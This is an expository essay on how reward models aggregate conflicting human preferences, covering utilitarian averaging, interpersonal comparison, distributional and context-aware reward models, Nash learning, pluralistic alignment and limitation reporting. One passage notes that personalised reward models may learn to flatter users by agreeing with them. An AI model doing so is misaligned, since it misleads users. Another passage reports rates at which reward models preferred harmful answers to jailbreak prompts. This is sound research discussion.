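Suppose every student is indifferent between getting a middling answer for certain and tossing a coin for the best answer or the worst. On the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, the worst, middling and best answers are then worth 0, 0.5 and 1. But perhaps the middling answer does a student only a quarter as much good as the best one, and the students accept it because they dislike risk. Measured by benefit, the answers are worth 0, 0.25 and 1. If all the students get the middling answer, their average utility is 0.5, the same as if half get the best answer and half get the worst. But their average benefit is 0.25 in the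 first case and 0.5 in the second. A utilitarian who wants to maximise benefit should therefore prefer the second case, whereas Harsanyi's sum ranks the two equally.

Harsanyi's defenders answer that the risks people would take for something are the best available measure of how much good it does them. John Broome has defended a version of this claim, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. The claim is reasonable, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't prove it. It also doesn't require equal weights, so justifying a simple average takes a further argument that everyone should count the same.

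Peter Diamond challenged the second premise in 1967. Suppose two people would benefit equally, each from a different answer, and the system can give only one answer to both. Always favouring the same person gives the same average utility as tossing a coin, though the coin seems fairer. If an AI system randomises between answers, its average utility is the average over the answers it gives, which can never be higher than the average utility of the best single answer. A developer who cares only about average utility therefore has no reason to vary the answers for the sake of fairness.

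### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

The averages of 0.40 and 0.70 assume that the well-off and the poorer students' utilities are on the same scale. Multiply all the poorer students' utilities by one tenth. A is now worth 0.01 to them and B is worth 0.1, and the averages become

$$\bar u(A) = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.364, \qquad \bar u(B) = 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

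The best answer changes from B to A, although every student still ranks the answers in the same order. If students always pick the answer they value more, every preference label also stays the same. The two answers tie when the multiplier is one sixth.

A developer could easily introduce a factor like this by accident. Suppose the developer measures utility by how much people would pay for an answer. Poorer students might offer a tenth as much for the same benefit because they have less to spend. Their poverty makes the grants valuable to them, but it would also lead the measure to favour the general tips.

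One remedy is to rescale each person's utilities so that their best answer counts as 1 and their worst as 0. With A, B and the off-topic answer C, this gives A an average of 0.64 and B an average of 0.90, whatever multiplier the developer started with. But the comparison depends on which other answers are in the set. Suppose the developer adds a link to a full scholarship for low-income students, worth 10 to the poorer students on the original scale and nothing to the others. After rescaling, the link is worth 1 to a poorer student, B only 0.1 and A only 0.01. A's average becomes 0.604 and B's 0.54, so A moves ahead although neither answer has changed.

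When they define distortion, Halpern and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, though each person's utilities need not span the full range. Comparing total benefits requires some assumption of this kind, but it also limits how much any one person can have at stake.

Random slips can't by themselves put people's utilities on a common scale. The poorer students would pick the wrong answer more often if their utilities were ten times smaller, but also if their rationality parameter $\beta$ were ten times smaller, because only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap can be inferred from comparisons. A developer who assumes that everyone has the same $\beta$ has therefore already decided how to compare people, and treats those who choose erratically as having little at stake, even if they were only tired. Halpern and colleagues mention the time people take to choose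 as another possible sign of how strongly they feel, but it has a similar weakness because some people read faster than others.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that science can't test comparisons of different people's satisfaction. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons constantly, by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. This reply is persuasive when the difference is large. For example, almost anyone would agree that learning about a grant matters more to a student who couldn't otherwise afford university than a slightly shorter answer matters to one who could. Harsanyi's method helps much less when the stakes are close, as they are near a multiplier of one sixth. The developer may then have to decide how to count people's interests, because no further measurement will settle it.

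### Other standards for a right answer

Other moral standards also identify a best answer, some without comparing utilities between people. This table shows whether A or B is better under each of four standards when the poorer students' utilities are divided by ten, unchanged, or multiplied by ten.

| Standard | One tenth | Unchanged | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | A | B | B |
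| Best for the worst-off | B | B | A |
| Highest product of utilities | B | B | B |
| Most people's choice | A | A | A |

A developer who gives priority to the worst-off judges each answer by the utility of the person it leaves with the least. John Rawls made the best-known case for this priority, although he applied it to a society's basic institutions rather than to individual decisions. With the original utilities, the worst-off person has 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B, so B is right by this standard. The developer still has to compare people's utilities to know who is worst off. If the poorer students' utilities are ten times as large, the well-off students are the worst-off under both answers, and A is right.

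Harsanyi objected that Rawls's rule of favoring the worst-off would let a tiny gain for one person justify any loss to everyone else. Suppose one answer gives 99 people a utility of 0.9 and one person 0.10, while another gives all 100 people 0.11. A developer who looks only at the worst-off must choose the second, although it lowers the average from 0.892 to 0.11.

Multiplying utilities instead of adding them is a milder way to favour equality. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the first answer and $3 \times 1 = 3$ for the second. The ranking of answers doesn't depend on the scale of a group's utilities, because multiplying them by a constant changes every answer's product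 by the same factor, but it does depend on what counts as zero. For example, adding 3 to the poorer students' utilities for both answers would put A ahead, though the gap in average utility would stay the same. A utilitarian can also object that multiplying favours equality even when this does no more good in total, as in the example from Halpern and colleagues.

Majority rule doesn't require a common scale or a common zero. Under it, an answer is right if most of the people affected would choose it, so here A is right by 60% to 40%. This has advantages when people don't trust the developer to judge how much they have at stake. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

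The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes versions of the jury theorem in which each person votes on what is best for themselves, and the majority tends to find what is best for most of them. A utilitarian would object that "best for most" ignores how much each person gains or loses. Sixty students gain 0.1 each from A, and forty lose 0.9 each. The entry notes that the strength of people's interests may matter as well as the number of people who share them. With three or more answers, majorities can also form a cycle, so "best for most" may not identify a single right answer.

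The last alternative starts from norms rather than utilities or votes. An answer is right if it follows norms that people with different aims could accept for the AI system's social role. Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that developers needn't find the true moral theory and should instead look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse as fair. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms.

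One such norm might be that an adviser who doesn't know a student's income should mention any aid the student could qualify for. Poorer students have a clear reason to accept this norm, and well-off students give up very little by accepting it. A norm against telling users falsehoods could rule out flattering someone about a bad business plan, or lying to the man about his dog, even if he would have preferred the lie. The norms could also differ between roles, since a system that writes fiction has to be free to make things up.

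A utilitarian will suspect that the norms worth accepting are those that do the most good in the long run. A ban on comforting lies, for instance, lets people rely on what the system tells them. If that is the only reason for the ban, the developer should replace it if another norm would raise utility more. Negotiated norms may also favour whoever has more power in the negotiation or leave out people who weren't invited. Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan et al. can respond to the problem of power, since they would judge an agreement by whether its terms are fair to everyone affected, but people also disagree about what is fair.

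If people agreed on norms, preference labels could still be right or wrong by those norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the jury theorems don't require moral truths that exist independently of human beings. They can also apply to a standard that people have constructed, provided it existed before the vote and doesn't depend on the result. If the people affected agreed that an adviser should mention any aid a student could qualify for, 101 competent and independent annotators could judge whether A follows that norm, and their majority would very probably be right. The number of students who prefer A would not be evidence of whether it follows the norm.

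## Can a reward model represent the disagreement itself?

If a reward model scores answer A 0.41 above answer B, it predicts that 60% of people will choose A. For the students who asked how to pay for university, the 60% figure doesn't show that poorer students strongly prefer the answer about grants, or even that there are two groups with different preferences. Researchers have designed several models that keep more of this information, but a system that uses them must still give each user an answer.

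### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a whole distribution of scores. The distribution stands for the different utilities that an answer has for different people, or for one person with different aims. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. The predicted probability that someone chooses $y$ over $y'$ is the probability that a random draw from the first distribution is higher than one from the second:

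$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the network spreads the probability over evenly spaced bins, so a distribution can have two peaks. Both versions train on ordinary anonymous preference labels.

Labels that record only the winner can reveal a spread when one answer is compared with many others. Suppose a poor answer has a mean of 0 and a good one has a mean of 2. An uncontroversial answer with a mean of 1 might beat the poor one 84% of the time and the good one 16% of the time, which fits a combined standard deviation of 1. An answer that half the people love and half hate wins about half its comparisons against either one. The model can fit that result only with a large spread. With the same mean of 1 and a combined standard deviation of 10, it predicts win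 rates of 54% and 46%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, with no indication of which labels were which. They then calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the texts account for. A low value suggests that something outside the texts affected people's choices. For the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined value shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two sets of labels. A developer can also read individual answers with a high variance to find out why people disagree.

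The researchers also used the distributions to choose between safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. When they compared answers by average score, the version with bins rated the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of the prompts, worse than an ordinary reward model's 25.1%. When they compared the bottom 1% of each distribution instead, the figure fell to 13.4%. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the more cautious rule, which would also reject a joke that most people loved and a few hated.

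The variance doesn't show who disagrees or why. The model also draws the two scores independently, although one person's utilities for two answers are often related. If the model had learned the true distributions of the students' utilities, A would win only when the model drew the well-off students' utility for both answers, so it would predict that A wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. But 60% of the students choose A, so training would push the model away from the true distributions.

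Later work used richer labels. Zhang and colleagues found that their single-score models couldn't pick out strongly divided cases. They also trained mean-and-variance models on labels from several annotators per case, and these did better. Padmakumar and colleagues kept a single score, but had a language model judge each pair ten times and trained for a wider gap between the two scores when the judgments agreed. The correlation with people's estimated preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one. However, one language model's judgments may vary for reasons unrelated to why people disagree, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using them this way is mixed.

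### Several reward functions instead of one

Another design uses a set of reward functions, each with its own consistent ranking of the answers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025), the set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that score A above B equals the share of people who prefer A. If function $r_j$ has weight $w_j$ and the weights add up to 1, the condition is

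$$\sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big] = p(A,B)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For the students, a function that ranks the answers A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another that ranks them B, A, C with weight 0.4 match every share exactly. Three equally weighted functions can also reproduce the cycle that defeats any single score, with one ranking the answers A-B-C, one B-C-A and one C-A-B.

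The set of reward functions needn't be large. Suppose a developer could pick 25 people at random and copy each person's ranking into a separate reward function. For any pair of answers, the share of functions that score the first answer higher would have a standard error of at most ten percentage points, whatever the size of the population. In practice, the developer doesn't have complete rankings and must train the functions to match the share of people who prefer each answer. That requires several labels for each pair, or a good estimate of how people would split, but no record of who gave which label.

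This is convenient, but it limits how we can interpret the functions. The share of people who prefer each answer in a pair doesn't show which tastes go together, so a reward function may combine one group's taste in jokes with another group's taste in poems and match no real person's preferences. And if people sometimes pick B only because they can hardly tell it from A, some of the functions will still rank B above A, as if a minority firmly preferred it.

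### Making the person or the situation an input

A developer who knows something about the user can give that information to the reward model. The reward becomes $r(x,z,y)$, where $z$ is the context, such as the user's income or stated aim. The model can then score A higher for a well-off student and B higher for a poorer one without treating either preference as a mistake.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate two ways in which such a model can go wrong. It can misjudge what people in the true context $c$ prefer, or the system can use a wrong context $\hat c$. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in utility between two answers and $\hat\Delta$ is the model's estimate, then

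$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

For a poorer student, B is actually better than A by 0.9. Suppose the model estimates 0.8 for poorer students and −0.1 for well-off ones, and the system wrongly assumes that this student is well off. The total error is 1.0, of which 0.1 comes from the model's estimate and 0.9 from the wrong assumption. Asking about income would remove most of the error, while better preference labels would barely help.

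To test whether reward models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 comparisons in which a change of context reverses the preference. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better answer depends on whether the essay should include nutritional facts or discuss the economics of the food industry. A reward model based on Mistral 7B, a small language model, picked the intended answer 51% of the time without the context and 87% of the time with it. Further training on similar examples raised its accuracy with context to 98.5%.

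The models could still fail to follow an instruction that contradicted their usual preferences. When the researchers said they were looking for bad answers, the original Mistral model agreed with people's ordinary choices on 65% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A model that followed the instruction would have agreed with few of them. Extra training reduced the figure only to 52%. These models are from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but adding a user's profile to the input may not change the scores as intended.

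The data needed per person can be modest. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would, and then asked it to infer the profile from a few of those choices. The trained reward model predicted 53% of the choices with no profile, 64% with one inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the real profile. Real people are likely to be harder to predict, because the same language model both made the choices and inferred the profiles, and because some real labels don't reflect a stable preference.

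Other methods learn numbers instead of a written profile. Halpern and colleagues describe models that treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared components:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, r_k(x,y)$$

The components $r_k$ might correspond to brevity, detail and warmth. The developer learns them from all the annotators' labels, and then has to estimate only three weights from a new user's choices. This works if the user's tastes are a mixture of the components, but not if the user cares about something that few annotators cared about.

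Training one reward model per group requires less data about each user, but group membership must predict people's preferences. In the PluriHarms study, traits such as education and politics poorly predicted people's ratings of harm. A reward model trained on such data to represent graduates would misjudge many of their preferences.

### Choosing a jury

When a decision affects people other than the user, it isn't obvious whose preferences the system should follow. For a moderator deciding whether to remove an insulting comment, the preferences of the people it insults may matter more than those of the average reader. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a method for such decisions in *Jury Learning* (2022). They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a comment. A person using the system then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six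 men. The program draws matching annotators, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. It can repeat this with many juries of the same makeup, so that the result depends less on which annotators it draws.

When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The method requires labels linked to individual annotators, information about those annotators, and enough labels from each to predict their other labels. Its predictions can be wrong, especially for groups with few members in the dataset.

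A jury of ten students with the same mix as the population would choose A by 6 to 4. A jury of four well-off and six poorer students would choose B by the same margin. The labels don't determine which jury is right. But whoever picks the jury has to state how much each group counts, whereas in an ordinary reward model that depends implicitly on who happened to be an annotator.

### Training without a score

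Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, drops the single score altogether. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Because it doesn't derive this probability from two separate scores, it can represent a cycle. The developer then treats training as a game between two policies, each of which wins when people prefer its answer, and looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

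$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

For a language model, Halpern and colleagues explain, training approaches this solution by self-play, in which the policy competes with versions of itself.

In the three-answer cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2/3 to 1/3, the solution is a policy that gives each answer one third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C, and always giving B or C has the same problem. Suppose instead that the policy gives the answers with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Against an opponent that always gives A, it gains when it gives C and loses when it gives B, so it needs $p_C \ge p_B$ to avoid losing. Against B it needs $p_A \ge p_C$, and against C it needs $p_B \ge p_A$. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal.

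The match with the three equal groups is partly a coincidence, because the probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, not on how many people like each answer best. Suppose that 40% of people rank the answers A-B-C, 30% rank them B-C-A and 30% rank them C-A-B. The solution is then to give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, although B and C are each the favourite of 30% of people.

If one answer beats every other, there is no lottery. Among the students, A beats both others, so without a KL penalty the policy gives everyone A. Nash learning doesn't assume that preferences fit on one scale, and its worst-case loss of average utility is lower than RLHF's. But when the majorities are consistent, it still favors the answer they prefer.

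### A guarantee for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to cases where the system knows which groups each user belongs to. Training a separate policy for each group is easy if every user belongs to only one, but a user may be over 40, a parent and a coffee expert. Six groups allow up to 64 combinations, so there would soon be too little data to train a policy for each.

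Their algorithm, which the paper presents for one prompt with a fixed list of answers, keeps a lottery over the answers for each group. It works as follows:

1. A user arrives, and the algorithm forms a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the groups that the user belongs to.
2. The user compares one pair of answers.
3. The algorithm moves each of those groups' lotteries towards the winner, and gives more weight to a group whose lottery did better than the mixture.
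4. After the last user, the final policy averages the mixtures from every round.

With enough comparisons, no single lottery beats the final policy by much within any group. The remaining error shrinks as more members of a group take part and grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If people choose by the logistic rule with a shared $\beta$, every group gets the worst-case bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. A group whose members share a favourite answer can have a much lower distortion, close to 1, if the KL limit lets the policy give that answer every time.

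Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure utility. In a parallel study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as various invented people would. The table gives the distortion for the group that did worst, where 1 means the group did as well as under its own best lottery.

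| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone together | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Learning what the whole population liked raised the average but left several groups worse off. The worst-served group did better with coffees handed out at random. Random choice did much worse with the answers about the sky, partly because two of the six were false.

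The coffee result is encouraging but limited. The researchers chose the groups partly by using a reserved sample of the ratings. They also kept every policy fairly close to an equal lottery, so no coffee could have a probability above about 73%. This helps explain why random choice came so near the best result. The guarantee also covers only a group's average, so if the students counted as one group, it would allow a policy that served the poorer students badly.

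### Three ways to use what the model knows

A developer who has represented the disagreement still has to decide how the system should respond to someone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three aims. A system with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers, one with steerable pluralism adapts to a particular user or point of view, and one with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a population would.

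The students' utilities show how much the choice matters. Answer B presents several views, since it covers both the general tips and the grants.

| What the system does | Well-off students | Poorer students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the majority's choice, A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Presents both kinds of help, B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Adapts to the student's known income | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
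| Gives A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Adapting is best here, but only if the system knows the student's income. If it guesses, and is equally accurate for both groups, it has to be right more than 86% of the time to do better than giving everyone B.

Presenting several views suits the woman asking whether to tell her dying father about the bankruptcy, because she can weigh the reasons herself. It works less well for someone who wants one penguin joke, and long lists of opinions tire readers. The developer also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Adapting the answer to the user works well when the user's situation or taste determines which answer helps, as when a doctor and a patient ask the same medical question.

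Matching the population's spread makes sense when the user wants the spread itself, for example in a simulated opinion poll. It is also useful in creative work, where thousands of people asking for a short story idea shouldn't all get the most popular one. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from a mixture of policies counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-scoring answers. But matching the spread would be a bad way to treat facts. If 10% of annotators thought the *Titanic* sank in 1913, one user in ten would get the wrong year.

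### Can adapting to people flatter or divide them?

A system that learns from one person's approval may learn to agree with that person. In pooled data, one annotator's liking for an opinion partly cancels another's dislike of it, but a personal reward model learns from only one person. Personalisation may also divide people. Two neighbours who ask whether a new tax raised unemployment could each get the answer that fits their politics, and then lack the shared facts they need to argue about it. Halpern and colleagues also mention the danger that personalised systems narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and they report calls to limit personalisation.

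One reply is that a developer can choose what the model adapts to. A user's income, expertise and preferred answer length can change which answer is useful without changing what is true. A single policy for everyone isn't neutral either, since it may give the minority the majority's answer.

This is a good defence of telling poorer students about grants, but it doesn't fully resolve the worry about the neighbours. The system could tell one only about studies that found job losses and the other only about studies that found none, without saying anything false to either. A rule against falsehood would therefore be too weak. On disputed questions, the system should also give each neighbour the main evidence against their own view, even if a personal reward model predicts that they won't like it.

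### Is a random answer fair to the person who gets it?

If the system gives A 60% of the time, most poorer students won't hear about the grants. Each student asks once and sees one answer, so matching the population's preferences across thousands of conversations does little for them.

Lotteries are sometimes the fairest option, but that rarely justifies giving random answers to people who want advice. John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that when several people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery at least gives each claim some recognition. But telling one student about grants takes nothing away from another, so the system doesn't need to ration the better answer. A poorer student also has a stronger claim to hear about grants than a well-off student has to a shorter answer.

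The defence is stronger when people must share one result. If a class of children wants a story and the three options form a cycle, two thirds of the class would prefer another story to whichever one the teacher picks. Drawing lots gives each group the same chance of getting its first choice. Random answers are also harmless when the options are about equally good for the user, as with two jokes the user has never heard.

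### Keeping the forecast apart from the decision

Many of these problems are easier to handle if the developer separates predicting what people want from deciding what to do about it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, defends this separation for predictions of yes-or-no facts. The developer first trains a model to give accurate probabilities, then applies a rule that reflects the cost of each kind of mistake. If acting needlessly costs $c_{\text{FP}}$ and failing to act when needed costs $c_{\text{FN}}$, the best rule is to act when the probability is at least

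$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

In the student example, the system doesn't know whether the person asking is poorer. Giving B to a well-off student has a loss of 0.1, and giving A to a poorer student has a loss of 0.9. The threshold is $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$, so the system should give B, which mentions grants, whenever there is at least a 10% chance that the student is poorer. If the developer later decides that the longer answer has a loss of 0.3 for well-off students, the threshold rises to 25% without any retraining of the model.

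The alternative is to build the costs into training by penalising some errors more than others. With unlimited data and computing power, this could lead to the same decisions, but Gans argues that in practice it can make the model learn less. Suppose a model trained only for accuracy separates students into two equal groups, with a 5% and a 30% chance of being poorer. A model trained with the costs built in might separate them less well and give 12% and 23%. Both are above the 10% threshold, so everyone gets B, including the students the first model put at 5%, and no later rule can recover the lost distinction.

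Gans assumes in his proof that building in how much each kind of error matters weakens the incentive to make sharp predictions, and he notes that this has to be checked for some common ways of weighting errors. He also assumes that whoever receives the probabilities uses them well. In a study by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists who received accurate probabilities from an AI system often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Gans shows that a cruder output with the preferences already built in can serve people better when they have little attention to spare. A chatbot's developer can avoid some of this problem by having a program apply the threshold, but presenting five opposing views still leaves the user to weigh them.

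Separating the forecast of disagreement from the threshold also lets evidence correct the forecast. If the model predicts that 40% of students will prefer B and only 20% do, the forecast is wrong. The students' preferences can't show that the 10% threshold is wrong, because it depends on how much a needless paragraph matters compared with a missed grant.

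## How should the assumption be stated as a limitation?

Preference labels can show that a forecast of people's choices is wrong, but they can't show whether a developer should aim for accuracy, popularity or average benefit. Readers of a paper about a reward model therefore need to know which of these the developer aimed for. The sentence "human preferences are subjective, which is a limitation" doesn't help, because it is true of every reward model trained on preference labels and gives them no way to tell which results to doubt.

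### A score and the thing it stands for

Social scientists often have to measure things that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) bring social scientists' methods for doing this to computer science. They call the thing someone wants to measure a construct, and the procedure that turns observable data into a number its operationalization. For instance, a researcher who uses income to measure the construct of socioeconomic status will underestimate the status of an artist with great wealth and a small salary.

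One example comes from American health care, where some providers use models to choose patients for extra help. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care as the measure. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of white patients with comparable needs. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly could therefore pick the wrong patients. In one model that researchers analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

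With a reward model, the construct might be an answer's accuracy, its popularity or its average utility, and the operationalization is a score fitted to preference labels. Jacobs and Wallach observe that computer scientists mostly test a model on how well it predicts held-out data. For a reward model, that test measures how well the score predicts labels, but not whether the labels track accuracy or utility. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, makes the same point about its own results, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who labelled its training data, because success shows only that the model fits their judgments.

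Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing two things. Reliability means that the measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. A New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on one measure of teaching quality and 96 the following year, which is hard to believe of his teaching. Validity means that the numbers measure what the researcher says they do, and it is always a matter of degree. For the students who asked how to pay for university, several of the aspects of validity that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish become questions a developer can investigate:

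- Content validity: does "Which answer is better?" cover everything the developer means by quality, including accuracy?
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with a measure the developer already has reason to trust, such as the verdicts of financial-aid officers?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores mainly track something else, such as length?
- Predictive validity: do students who get high-scoring answers go on to claim more of the aid they qualify for?
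- Consequential validity: who is worse off if a chatbot acts on the scores?

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge answers, so replacing a reward model with a judge doesn't avoid these questions.

"Helpful" is probably a contested construct, one that people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Jacobs and Wallach think researchers should be able to measure a contested construct as long as they state which meaning they have chosen. They consider this more practical than insisting on a single agreed meaning before measuring anything, as some social scientists do. They add that arguments over these meanings are arguments about values, and that the people affected by the result can't easily join in when the argument is made in mathematics.

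### What a useful statement contains

Researchers already have several templates for this kind of disclosure. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes a short document to accompany each trained model, listing the model's assumptions, its intended and unintended uses, results for different groups of people, and relevant groups missing from the test data. For the labels, developers should report who the annotators were, their instructions and pay, and how often they agreed. *Healthsheet* (2022), a template for medical datasets, also asks whether the dataset contains every label or only a summary.

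*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) advises developers to read its questions before they collect data. This matters for preference labels because developers cannot ask anonymous annotators the same question again.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, used its 2024 checklist to ask authors to point out strong assumptions, explain how these might fail in practice and say what would follow. It also told reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major conferences on language technology, requires a section on limitations and can reject a paper that lacks one.

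For a reward model, a useful statement needs six pieces of information:

- The quantity the developer wants the score to estimate. "How often students prefer this answer" and "how much this answer helps students" are different claims about the same number.
- The population. When 40% of the students are poorer, the answer that mentions grants (B) has the higher average utility. If only 5% of users are poorer, the general tips (A) do, by 0.575 to 0.525.
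- The question annotators answered. "Which answer do you prefer?" and "Which answer should the system give someone it knows nothing about?" can get different labels from the same person.
- The rule for merging labels. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems keep only majority labels, and this choice can reverse a ranking.
- The cases where the assumption is likely to fail, such as questions on which one answer matters a great deal to a minority.
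- The conclusions that would then change, so that readers can tell whether the problem affects the result they care about.

The first four describe what the developer did. The last two take more work, because the developer has to test something.

### What published papers have disclosed

In the 2022 InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues disclosed that their annotators, selected partly for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. More than 96% of the dataset was in English. The annotators weren't the users who had written the prompts, so they might have misjudged what those users wanted. The researchers also changed the priorities between stages, putting helpfulness first during training but asking annotators to put truthfulness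 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Ouyang and colleagues also gave a specific and useful warning that following the average annotator may be wrong when a text particularly affects a minority, whose preferences perhaps ought to count for more. But because most comparisons had only one label, they couldn't tell which of their own cases divided people, or whether any of their results depended on those cases.

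Other early papers disclosed their limitations in different ways. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* states that its comparisons have no unambiguous ground truth, and that annotators often disagree even when they understand the task the same way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time, and that this figure excludes comparisons where either side was indifferent. Without that detail, a reader would assume the figure covered all the close calls.

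In *Llama 2* (2023), Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta broke down their reward model's accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. For helpfulness, the model matched about 81% of the choices that annotators marked as significantly better but only about 55% of those where they saw a negligible difference, a gap that a single average would have hidden.

Recent papers interpret disagreement differently. *SoliReward* (2025) treats forced choices between generated video clips of similar quality as a source of noise. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge long research reports, three annotators with doctoral training ranked the reports separately and then discussed their differences. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The researchers discarded the cases that discussion didn't settle, because each report might have its own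 advantages, with no clear winner. That is a good reason, and they stated it openly, but it means the benchmark doesn't measure how well reward models handle such cases.

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) examined their labels before training anything on them. Two panels of five professional designers compared the output of four image generators on nine criteria. The researchers measured how much the designers agreed, how large the majorities were and how often majority preferences formed a cycle, then compared the results with what random choices would produce. The designers agreed more than they would have by chance on every criterion, but typography and spatial accuracy carried about twice as much signal as colour harmony. A developer can see from these results on which criteria a single score would be least trustworthy.

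### How accurate can a reward model be?

Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the test cases and split 60 to 40 on the rest. A reward model that always picks the more popular answer matches a randomly chosen annotator's label on all of the first half and 60% of the second, or 80% overall. No model that sees only the prompt and the answers can expect to do better. If $p$ is the share of people who choose the first answer in a case, then

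$$\text{best accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p,\,1-p)\big], \qquad \text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

where agreement is how often two annotators choose the same answer. Here it is 76%, a little below the best possible accuracy.

The same reward model scores 100% when tested against the majority label of the whole population, though it hasn't improved and 40% of people still disagree with it on half the cases. If the majority labels come from small panels, the best expected score is about 82% with three people and 84% with five, because a small panel often has a majority for the less popular answer. A developer who discards the divided cases gets 100% again, even if the model picks the less popular answer in every one of them. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the paper states which labels and cases it covers.

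Agreement alone doesn't determine the ceiling. For an agreement rate $a$, the best accuracy lies between two limits:

$$a \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

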